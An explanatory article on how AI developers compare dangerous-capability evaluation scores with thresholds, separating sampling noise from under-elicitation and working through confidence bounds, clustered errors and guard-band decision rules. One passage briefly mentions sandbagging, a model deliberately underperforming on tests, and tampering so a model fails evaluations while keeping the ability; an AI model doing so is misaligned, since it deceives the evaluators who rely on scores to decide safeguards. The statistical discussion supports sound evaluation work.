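# Capability Margins and Confidence Bounds: Separating Noise from Under-Elicitation in AI Evaluation Scores

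## Thresholds, margins and the two gaps

AI developers and regulators use test scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They set a threshold and compare the model's score with it. A test can understate what a model can do, so many also want the score to be some distance below the threshold before they treat the model as below it. That distance is the capability margin, which some documents call a safety margin or a buffer.

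Suppose a model solves 38 of 100 hacking tasks, and a legal duty to protect it against theft applies at 50%. Whether the 12-point margin is enough depends on how the score could be wrong. By chance, the tasks may have been unusually hard for this model, or its answers may have been worse than usual. A longer test would reduce that error. But the testers may also have given the model clumsy instructions, no way to run code, or one attempt where a real attacker would make fifty. A longer test under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of much the same low score.

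*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to risky decisions, while one that is too strict holds back useful models and may have lost its credibility by the time a real risk appears.

### Evaluations and thresholds

Gekker and colleagues define an evaluation as an assessment of an AI system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints. Constraints such as a time limit, a cap on attempts or a missing internet connection change the result, so a score describes a model together with a setup.

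A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a safeguard or legal duty begins to apply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, places it where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Safety policies often state such levels in words. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, has a "critical capability level" for models that help "low to medium resourced actors" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Someone has to turn that description into a score before an evaluation result of 38% can be compared with it.

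Gekker and colleagues give the example of an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official worries that software developers without security training who work inside critical infrastructure might attack it. These developers already know the network, so skill at scouting it from outside doesn't matter much, but they lack the ability to move from one machine to the next without setting off the defences. The threshold is therefore that the system can write code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time.

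The translation is rarely this simple. Shah and colleagues note that a phrase such as "meaningfully increases" takes a lot of work to make testable, and that ethics or cost often rule out testing the real thing. Testers can't have an amateur try to build a bioweapon, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about the process. If the substitute is poor, the threshold is in the wrong place, and no margin calculated from the scores will reveal the error. The notation below takes the threshold as given.

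Developers set most of these thresholds themselves. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most outline dangerous capability levels and compare evaluation results with them. Under such a policy, the same company typically sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds outside supervision. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, providers may choose to rely on the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office then assesses them. But the code lets companies choose many of the numbers. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), it requires them to define measurable risk tiers in advance. It also asks them for a safety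 margin.

A margin can be built into the threshold itself. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model can't do serious harm by cyberattack, suggests that a conservative enough threshold can make up for the limits of a test. A developer who worries that a test may understate a model's ability by 10 points can keep the threshold at 50% and require scores below 40%, or can write 40% into the policy as the threshold. Both lead to the same decisions, but a reader of the second policy can't tell how far the threshold was lowered to allow for error.

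### Noise and under-elicitation

The 38 could be wrong in two ways, and each needs its own symbol. In the table, the person deciding would know only the first two values. The other four are invented to show how the quantities relate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Capability threshold: the score at which the duty applies | 50% |
| ŝ | Observed score: the share of tasks solved in the evaluation that was actually run | 38% |
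| μ | Expected score: the average the same setup would give over endless runs and tasks of the same kind | 42% |
| ε | Sampling noise: ŝ − μ | −4 points |
| c | Reachable capability: the expected score under the best elicitation that a specified actor could plausibly apply | 52% |
| g | Elicitation gap: c − μ | +10 points |

Elicitation here means everything testers or users do to draw out a model's ability: the prompts, the tools, the agent software that lets the model act over many steps, the computing budget, and fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Two equations connect the symbols:

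ŝ = μ + ε

c = μ + g

The decision-maker sees ŝ, but the danger depends on c. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the distance between them:

c − ŝ = g − ε

In the example this is 10 − (−4), or 14 points, so the margin of 12 was too small and the model is over the threshold. If the testers repeated the exercise with 10,000 tasks of the same kind, the noise would nearly disappear and the observed score would settle near 42%. Reachable capability would still be 52%, and the testers would still draw the wrong conclusion despite having a very precise score.

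Noise can raise a score as easily as lower it. A different hundred tasks might have suited the model better. And because language models normally choose their words partly at random, the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Over many repetitions these errors average out to zero, which is why μ is called the expected score. The standard error measures their typical size. Gekker and colleagues recommend including enough similar tasks in a test to be confident that a result doesn't come from the model getting "lucky/unlucky".

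The elicitation gap, g, is usually positive because reachable capability, c, is defined as the *best* result the actor could get. The actor can usually copy whatever the testers did, so c is normally at least as high as μ. It will usually be higher, since the testers are unlikely to have found the best method on the first try. The exception is when the testers have means that the actor lacks. If a developer fine-tunes a model for hacking, but the actor can only type into a public chat window, the test may overstate what that actor could reach, which would make g negative.

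Refusals can open the gap even when no one has been careless. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse hacking requests and then tests its hacking ability. The model refuses a third of the tasks, which lowers μ, but c stays the same for an actor who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can fine-tune the refusals away. Shah and colleagues therefore want tests run on models without safeguards that suppress their abilities. They also see active elicitation as a check against someone altering a model to fail the test while keeping the ability. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, would widen the gap in the same way.

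The sign of g is therefore fairly safe to assume, but its size is not. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a model's abilities optimally, and that a failed attempt to elicit an ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. On this view, an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound.

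### Reachable by whom

Shah and colleagues describe capability elicitation as finding the score that represents the full capabilities likely to be accessible with a certain amount of enhancement after training, such as fine-tuning, prompting techniques or more computing power when the model answers. The amount should be comparable to what "a motivated bad actor" would carry out. That actor's effort is therefore the standard that testers try to match with their own.

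The value of c therefore differs from person to person. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies and found little consistency. The AI company Magic describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million of computing power. Other policies refer to "well-resourced" actors without giving a figure, and some name a type of harm but no actor. For comparison, the research organisation RAND drew up five tiers of attackers for the theft of model weights, and the second-lowest is a single competent individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The model from the example could plausibly reach 44% when used by that individual and 57% when used by Magic's undergraduate, in which case twelve points would be enough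 for the first but too few for the second.

Zhang calls realism "an actor-relative property" and gives the number of attempts allowed per task as an example. Testers often count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. Whether they should allow five attempts or a hundred depends on how long the actor can keep going and how much the actor can spend. If a policy specifies neither, testers have no way to choose.

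The period matters as well as the budget. A company that serves a model from its own computers can cut off an abuser or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. An actor then has unlimited time to improve on the original test, so any end date for c is somewhat arbitrary.

Some documents tie elicitation to an actor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires elicitation to match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. It is less clear whether developers can show that they have done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks because it listed sensible methods, including fine-tuning and tool use, but didn't connect them to any account of what attackers would try.

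Google accepts in its framework that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and says that evaluations must be conservative for that reason. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than its own staff, who use the models for this work anyway. Google may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence. In the notation used here, Google is assuming that g is small when the testers are among the most motivated users in the world. That seems reasonable for AI research, but it provides no reassurance about weapons, because a responsible company has good reason not to be the most motivated user there.

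Even when the actor, the budget and the period are settled, someone has to decide when to stop eliciting. Shah and colleagues write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done." They consider a cautious rule of putting in more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for the quality of the effort. They think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of time that could go into other safety work, and they leave the question open. The answer depends partly on how much risk to accept, which test data can't settle.

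### Gains after the test

Margins often also cover improvements that haven't happened yet. Developers can't test continuously, and a model that was safely below the threshold in March may be above it in June. Noise and the elicitation gap are errors in the March measurement, whereas later gains change c itself, so they matter even if the March measurement was perfect.

The stated purpose of the buffer in the first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, was to cover the gap between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The 2026 version keeps the buffer by setting "alert thresholds" slightly before the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next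 full assessment. It also allows for more frequent tests or different alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer.

One kind of later gain is hard to distinguish from the elicitation gap. Someone outside the company may find a better way to use a released model without changing its weights. Shah and colleagues warn that such a discovery could reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. Whether the gain belongs in g depends on the period attached to c. If c means what an actor could do over the next year, the developer has to guess which techniques will appear in that year and include their effects in g. If c means what an actor could do today, the effects of those techniques are later gains. Either convention works as long as the developer states it and counts each improvement exactly once.

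The difference matters because testing sooner helps with later gains but not with a gap that already existed. Suppose successive versions of the model in the example gain two points a month, and the next test is six months away. Growth alone would use up the 12-point margin, leaving none for an unlucky draw of tasks or an attacker with better tools.

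## How a confidence bound is computed for an evaluation score

The model in the example solved 38 of 100 hacking tasks, but a real attacker would give it different ones. The decision-maker therefore needs an estimate of μ, the expected score over all tasks of that kind, and limits on how far the observed 38% could be from it. Pollsters use the same basic method to estimate a country's opinion from a thousand interviews.

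### Treating the tasks as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a test's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Anthropic, where Miller works, calls this a "question universe" in its plain-language summary, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024). The aim is to separate the model's underlying skill from its luck in which questions it got.

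The standard error follows in a few steps. Score each task 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it fails. For a task drawn at random, the average result is μ. The variance is the average of the squared results minus the square of the average. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of the squares is also μ, and the variance is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

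SE = √(μ(1 − μ)/n)

μ is unknown, so testers substitute the observed score. For a score of 38 out of 100, this gives a standard error of √(0.38 × 0.62/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Miller converts the standard error to an interval using the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), however the individual results are distributed. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the 95% interval here is 38 ± 9.5, or 28.5% to 47.5%. If only one limit matters, testers can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side and use 1.645 instead of 1.96. The upper bound, U, is then 46.0% and the lower bound, L, is 30.0%. The decision rule determines which bound to compare with a threshold.

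The 95% describes the method. If the testers repeatedly drew a fresh hundred tasks and computed an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain μ. Any single interval either contains μ or doesn't. The interval in the example contains it, since μ is 42%.

Testers rarely draw tasks at random. They write the ones they can think of or collect them from competitions, so the population that the tasks supposedly come from is mostly hypothetical. It is still useful to assume such a population if the attacker's tasks resemble the ones in the test. If they don't, μ describes the wrong population, and the standard error does not reflect that mismatch.

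### More tasks or more runs

The 4.9 points reflect both chance in which tasks were drawn and chance in the model's answers. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i, the between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of pᵢ across the population of tasks. The within-task (run-to-run) variance, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). They add up to the total variance, μ(1 − μ).

Running each task K times and averaging the results divides the within-task part by K. It does nothing to the between-task part, because the tasks are still the same ones:

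SE² = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/n

Suppose σ_b² is 0.16 and σ_w² is 0.08. They add up to 0.24, which fits an expected score of 40%.

| Tasks (n) | Runs per task (K) | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.0 points |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

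With 100 tasks, the standard error never falls below 4.0 points, no matter how many times the model repeats them. Adding 50 tasks, run once each, lowers the standard error as much as repeating the first 100 indefinitely. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) reaches the same result for benchmark prompts. It splits the variance into within-prompt and between-prompt parts and finds that the number of answers per prompt does not change the between-prompt part.

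How much repetition helps depends on how the variance divides between σ_b² and σ_w². Miller works through a case where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so σ_b² = 1/12 and σ_w² = 1/6. Two runs per question then cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition helps more here than in the table because run-to-run variance is a larger share of the total.

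When a tester runs each of 100 tasks ten times, Miller recommends averaging the runs for each task first and then computing the standard error from the 100 averages. Ten runs of one task aren't ten independent draws from the population, so entering n = 1,000 in the first formula would give a standard error of 1.5 points instead of the correct 4.1.

One run per task is enough to compute a valid standard error, since the spread of the results includes both between-task and within-task variance, but it isn't enough to estimate the two separately. With two or more runs per task, the spread of results within each task gives an estimate of σ_w². The variance of the task averages estimates σ_b² + σ_w²/K, so subtracting the estimate of σ_w²/K gives an estimate of σ_b². A tester can use these estimates to decide whether to spend the remaining budget on new tasks or on more runs of existing tasks.

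For some multiple-choice tests, testers can remove the within-task part altogether. If the model answers with a single letter and doesn't reason in writing first, they can use the probability it assigns to the correct letter as the score for the question. This doesn't work for tests in which a model takes many steps with tools, so repeated runs are the only way to reduce the within-task part there.

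### Related tasks

All of this assumes that each task is an independent draw, but many tests contain groups of related tasks. A reading test might have several questions about one passage, and a hacking test might have five tasks on the same simulated network. A model that can't get into the network fails all five, and those failures provide less information than failures on five separate networks would.

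Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. They add a term for every pair of different tasks i and j in the same group, or cluster, where s is the result on a task:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − ŝ)(sⱼ − ŝ)

If the model tends to solve both tasks in a pair or fail both, the products are positive on average and the standard error grows. If the results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the standard error is close to the ordinary one. If all results in a cluster are identical, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

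The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, 3.05 times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test, RACE-H.

A shorter formula is useful when planning a test. If each cluster has m tasks, and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 100 hacking tasks consist of five tasks on each of 20 networks, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 4.9 to 8.4 points. The model's score is still 38 out of 100, but the one-sided upper bound rises from 46% to 52%, which is above the 50% threshold.

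In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how reusing templates affects confidence intervals on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems many times, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage (how often it contained the score it was meant to estimate) fell from 99% to 51%.

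Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, restored coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ in general. Qiu found lower coverage on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Resampling gave 53% coverage for tests of 40 tasks from two repositories, and no coverage for tests from a single repository, because there was no other repository to compare it with.

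Estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems and to 94% or 95% on the programming tasks. The correlation was around 0.74 between variants of a maths template but only 0.037 between tasks from the same repository, so an estimate from one benchmark can't be used for another.

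Widening the interval failed for a scoring rule that capability testers often use. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened interval reached only 76% coverage with ten templates. Qiu couldn't fully separate the possible causes and advises testers to label such intervals uncalibrated.

### Small tests and zero successes

Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation for detecting a three-point difference between two models. Specialised tests are often much smaller because good tasks are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to make.

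The normal approximation is most visibly wrong when a model fails every task. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the formula gives √(0 × 1/20) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that 20 failures are enough to prove the model could never succeed.

There is a better way to ask how high μ could be. If μ were 5%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which is no surprise. At 10% it would be 12%. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

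(1 − U)²⁰ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

When a model fails all n tasks and n is more than about 30, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound. For example, 100 failures in 100 tasks give an upper bound of about 3%. To bring the upper bound below the 10% threshold in the earlier example, the official would need at least 29 failures in a row. A 1% threshold would require 299. These must be failures on different, unrelated tasks. If a model fails the same 20 tasks ten times each, testers can't use 200 as n.

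The same reasoning works when there are some successes. The exact bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of μ at which there is a 5% chance of a result at or below the observed one. Its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% at any sample size, provided the tasks are independent.

Two alternatives are less strict. Wilson's method keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of μ instead of from the observed score. A candidate stays in the interval if

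|ŝ − μ| ≤ z√(μ(1 − μ)/n)

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Because the right-hand side is zero only when μ is exactly 0 or 1, the interval no longer collapses when the model fails every task.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of μ was before the test. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, μ follows a Beta distribution after the test, with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. The upper bound is the point below which 95% of that distribution lies. The range from 0 to this bound is called a credible interval, and μ does have a 95% probability of lying within it, given the prior and the test results.

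| Method, one-sided 95% upper bound | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 38 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 13.0% | 46.0% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 19.6% | 46.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 13.3% | 20.7% | 46.2% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 13.9% | 21.6% | 46.7% |

The choice of method hardly matters for a score of 38 out of 100, but it matters a good deal for a score of 1 out of 20, where the normal bound is lower than the exact bound for a score of 0 out of 20.

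Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals fail, using simulated tests because nobody knows a real model's true success rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all, and repeated this five times. They then computed intervals by each method and counted how many contained the true rate.

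Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much the average varies, also missed too often. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sample sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two and consider the exact interval too wide in practice.

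Their simulation favored the Bayesian method, however, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When they instead concentrated the true rates near high, middle or low values, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, though this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

A method with good average coverage can also have poor coverage under some conditions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the methods at particular sample sizes and success rates. Wilson coverage is usually within 2.5 points of 95%, but it drops to 89% with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. By symmetry, the same drop occurs at a true rate of 5%, and many dangerous-capability results are near that rate. The exact interval's coverage is almost always above 95%, and the paper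 describes its extra width as a modest drawback. The wider interval may well be worth using when an evaluator needs to rule out a dangerous capability.

Researchers do not agree on how small a test can be. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson intervals for agents that operate a computer, and claims near-correct coverage with as few as three runs. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Even with correct coverage, a tiny test gives little information. If an agent fails all three of its runs, the exact upper bound on its success rate is still 63%.

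None of these methods for single proportions accounts for clusters. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. In small tests, intervals based on either ordinary or clustered standard errors fell short of their stated coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached it, and the simulated data again came from the model that the method assumed.

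### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Sometimes a tester wants to know only how a model performs on one fixed set of questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this case in its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. In the notation used here, generalized accuracy is μ, and benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the n tasks in the test.

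The best estimate of both is usually about the same number, but the error bars are different. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so luck in the draw of tasks plays no part and only run-to-run variance remains:

SE_benchmark = √(σ_w²/(nK))

With the variances from the earlier table, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is 2.8 points at one run per task and 0.9 points at ten. For generalized accuracy, it is 4.9 and 4.1 points, respectively. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, is therefore valid for generalized accuracy but overestimates the standard error for benchmark accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's summary, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In that case, the higher-scoring model may be better only at the benchmark's particular questions.

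NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. For a capability threshold, generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant one, because attackers will not limit themselves to the hundred tasks in the test. A developer who reports the ten-run error of 0.9 points has measured performance on those tasks very precisely, but the uncertainty about performance on another hundred tasks is still about 4 points.

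Keller and colleagues also propose a different way to estimate generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Other fields have used it for a long time, but AI evaluators seldom do. In its simplest form for solved and unsolved tasks, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and connects them to the chance of success, p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 12% when the difficulty is two units higher. The method is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as the abilities, with random ones, such as the difficulties, which it treats as draws from a distribution, typically a normal one. It estimates that distribution, then averages the chance of success over it to get the generalized accuracy.

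NIST tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were widest with the simple average, narrower with several runs per question, and narrowest with the mixed model.

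The mixed model gains this precision by making more assumptions. NIST says that its intervals are sound when the model is "well specified", meaning that the assumed structure fits the data, and that the method offers some ways to check this. A small safety test with one AI model and few tasks provides little data for these checks, so a wider interval that assumes less may be the safer choice.

The method also estimates the variance split for each group of questions. For example, a set of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on Penguins varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore add more precision to the Formal Fallacies score, while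 new questions would add more to the Penguins score.

Estimated question difficulties can also expose faults in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for humans and for AI models, or that the labels may be wrong even for humans. Either way, a tester who picks questions labeled "expert" may not get a hard sample.

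NIST calls the ability that a mixed model estimates a "latent" capability, but it is latent only in the sense that it isn't observed directly. The method infers it from answers that the AI models gave under the testers' own prompts and tools, so it corresponds to μ rather than to reachable capability, c. Estimating c would require answers obtained with better elicitation.

### A fixed setup

All these intervals, from the normal approximation to the mixed model, assume that the test setup stays the same. If we repeated the evaluation many times with new tasks and new runs, but the same prompt, tools, attempt limit and model settings, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score for that setup.

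Changing a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, can change its expected score. Some testers lower the temperature to zero to eliminate variance between runs. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of a correct answer, at normal temperature, is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. The expected score is 67%. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets right exactly those questions where its chance was above one half. These make up three quarters of the questions, so the expected score rises to 75%. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance, unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature.

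A large enough test at the normal temperature would give an interval that excluded 75%. That interval would be correct because it is for the expected score at that temperature. Similarly, a correct interval for μ in the hacking example can exclude the 52% that an attacker could reach with better tools.

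## Lower bound or upper bound: decision rules at a threshold

Suppose a second model takes the same test and solves 55 of the 100 hacking tasks. Its score is above the 50% threshold, but the standard error is 5.0 points, so the one-sided 95% bounds are L = 46.8% and U = 63.2%. The expected score could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. To decide whether the duty to protect the model applies, the developer needs a decision rule as well as the interval.

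### Three rules

A policy can use the score or either of its bounds:

- The point rule: treat the model as above T if ŝ > T.
- The lower-bound rule: treat the model as above T if L > T.
- The upper-bound rule: treat the model as above T unless U < T.

At a score of 55 out of 100, the point rule and the upper-bound rule both put the model above the threshold. The lower-bound rule does not, because the lower bound L is only 46.8%.

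On a test of 100 independent tasks, safeguards begin at 59 solved tasks under the lower-bound rule, 51 under the point rule and 42 under the upper-bound rule. The table gives the chance that a developer treats a model as above the threshold.

| Expected score (μ) | Lower-bound rule | Point rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.1% | 2% | 38% |
| 45% | 0.3% | 13% | 76% |
| 50% | 4% | 46% | 96% |
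| 55% | 24% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If μ is 55%, the lower-bound rule triggers safeguards in only about a quarter of tests. The upper-bound rule almost always triggers them for such a model, but it also triggers them in about three-quarters of tests on a model with an expected score of 45%.

The rules place the burden of proof on different people. Under the lower-bound rule, whoever wants safeguards has to show that the model is above the threshold, so noise makes safeguards less likely. The upper-bound rule requires the developer to show that the model is below the threshold, and noise then makes expense or delay for the developer more likely.

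The choice of bound affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. With only ten tasks, the exact lower bound exceeds 50% only if the model solves at least nine. A model with an expected score of 55% would solve that many 2% of the time, so a developer who wants to avoid safeguards does best with a tiny test. Under the upper-bound rule, the same ten tasks would clear a model only if it solved at most one. Even a model with an expected score of 20% would miss clearance 62% of the time, so its developer would have good reason to pay for more tasks.

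More tasks bring the rules closer together. For the lower-bound rule, the chance of triggering is roughly the share of a normal distribution that lies below

(μ − T)/SE − 1.645

The first term grows with the number of tasks. With an expected score of 55% and a threshold of 50%, counting whole tasks gives these results:

| Tasks (n) | Solved tasks needed for L > 50% | Chance of triggering |
|---|---|---|
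| 25 | 17 | 13% |
| 100 | 59 | 24% |
| 400 | 217 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 526 | 94% |

A developer would need about 610 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that this model is over the threshold, and about 1,070 for a 95% chance. Halving the distance to the threshold would quadruple both numbers. By symmetry, the last column also gives the chance that the upper-bound rule clears a model with an expected score of 45%.

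### Guard bands

Engineers faced this choice long before AI developers did. An inspector has to decide whether a product meets a legal limit after measuring it with an imperfect instrument. The standard guide is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

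The guide calls the point rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. If a measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so people who use simple acceptance usually also cap the measurement uncertainty. One legal scheme for checking instruments limits twice the standard error to a third of the largest permitted error. An AI policy could similarly cap twice the standard error at, for example, 3 points, which would take about 1,100 tasks for scores near 50%.

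The alternative is to move the acceptance limit away from the legal limit. The guide calls the space between them a guard band. In guarded acceptance, the inspector accepts a product only if its measurement is within the legal limit by at least the width of the guard band. This lowers the consumer's risk, which is the risk of accepting a bad product. In guarded rejection, the inspector rejects a product only if its measurement is over the legal limit by at least that width. This lowers the producer's risk, which is the risk of rejecting a good product. Each kind of guard band reduces one risk but increases the other.

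The upper-bound rule is guarded acceptance. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50%, its guard band is about 8 points wide. A capability margin that covered only noise would be the same as this guard band. OIML describes two standard errors as a common width, which would be about 10 points here. If the errors are normally distributed, a guard band of that width keeps the probability that an accepted product is bad to 2.3% or less.

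The lower-bound rule is guarded rejection, which the guide illustrates with speeding tickets. If a police radar has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for measured speeds of at least 107 km/h. A laboratory applies the same rule when it screens animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and the laboratory flags samples that measure at least 2.37, to be 95% sure that they are over the limit. Flagged samples then go through a confirmation procedure.

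A speeding ticket can end up in court, so a false accusation is the error to avoid. Whether a dangerous-capability test should give AI developers the same protection depends on what each error costs. Let A be the cost of protecting a model that didn't need it, B the cost of clearing a model that did, and p the probability that the model is above the threshold. Protecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and clearing it has an expected cost of pB. The two are equal when

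p = A/(A + B)

Someone with no prior view about μ can read the 95% upper-bound rule as "clear the model only if p is below 5%". This cut-off is right if a missed danger (B) is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard (A). The lower-bound rule requires p to be above 95% before applying safeguards, which makes sense if an unnecessary safeguard is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. The point rule treats the two errors as equally bad. The lower-bound rule seems hard to defend on these grounds for weapons capabilities, though something close to the point rule might suit a case where the safeguard is a minor burden and the harm is mild. OIML likewise treats the position of the limits as a business or policy decision.

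The guide also assumes that whoever makes the measurement has already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. The nandrolone laboratory checked for such errors by adding a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and measuring them. To do the same, AI testers would need a model whose reachable capability they already knew. Without such a check, a guard band calculated from the standard error covers ε but not g.

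### What under-elicitation does to each bound

The elicitation gap doesn't affect L and U in the same way. If g is zero or positive, then whenever L is a correct lower bound on μ, we have

L ≤ μ ≤ c

Because reachable capability c is above the expected score μ, a valid lower bound on μ is also a valid lower bound on c, with coverage for c at least as high as for μ. A valid upper bound U on μ may not bound c, since c could be on either side of U even when μ ≤ U.

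The first model solved 38 tasks, which gave bounds of 30% and 46%. Its expected score was 42% and its reachable capability was 52%. The lower bound is correct for both quantities, but the upper bound is correct only for the expected score. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer would clear a model that is over the threshold.

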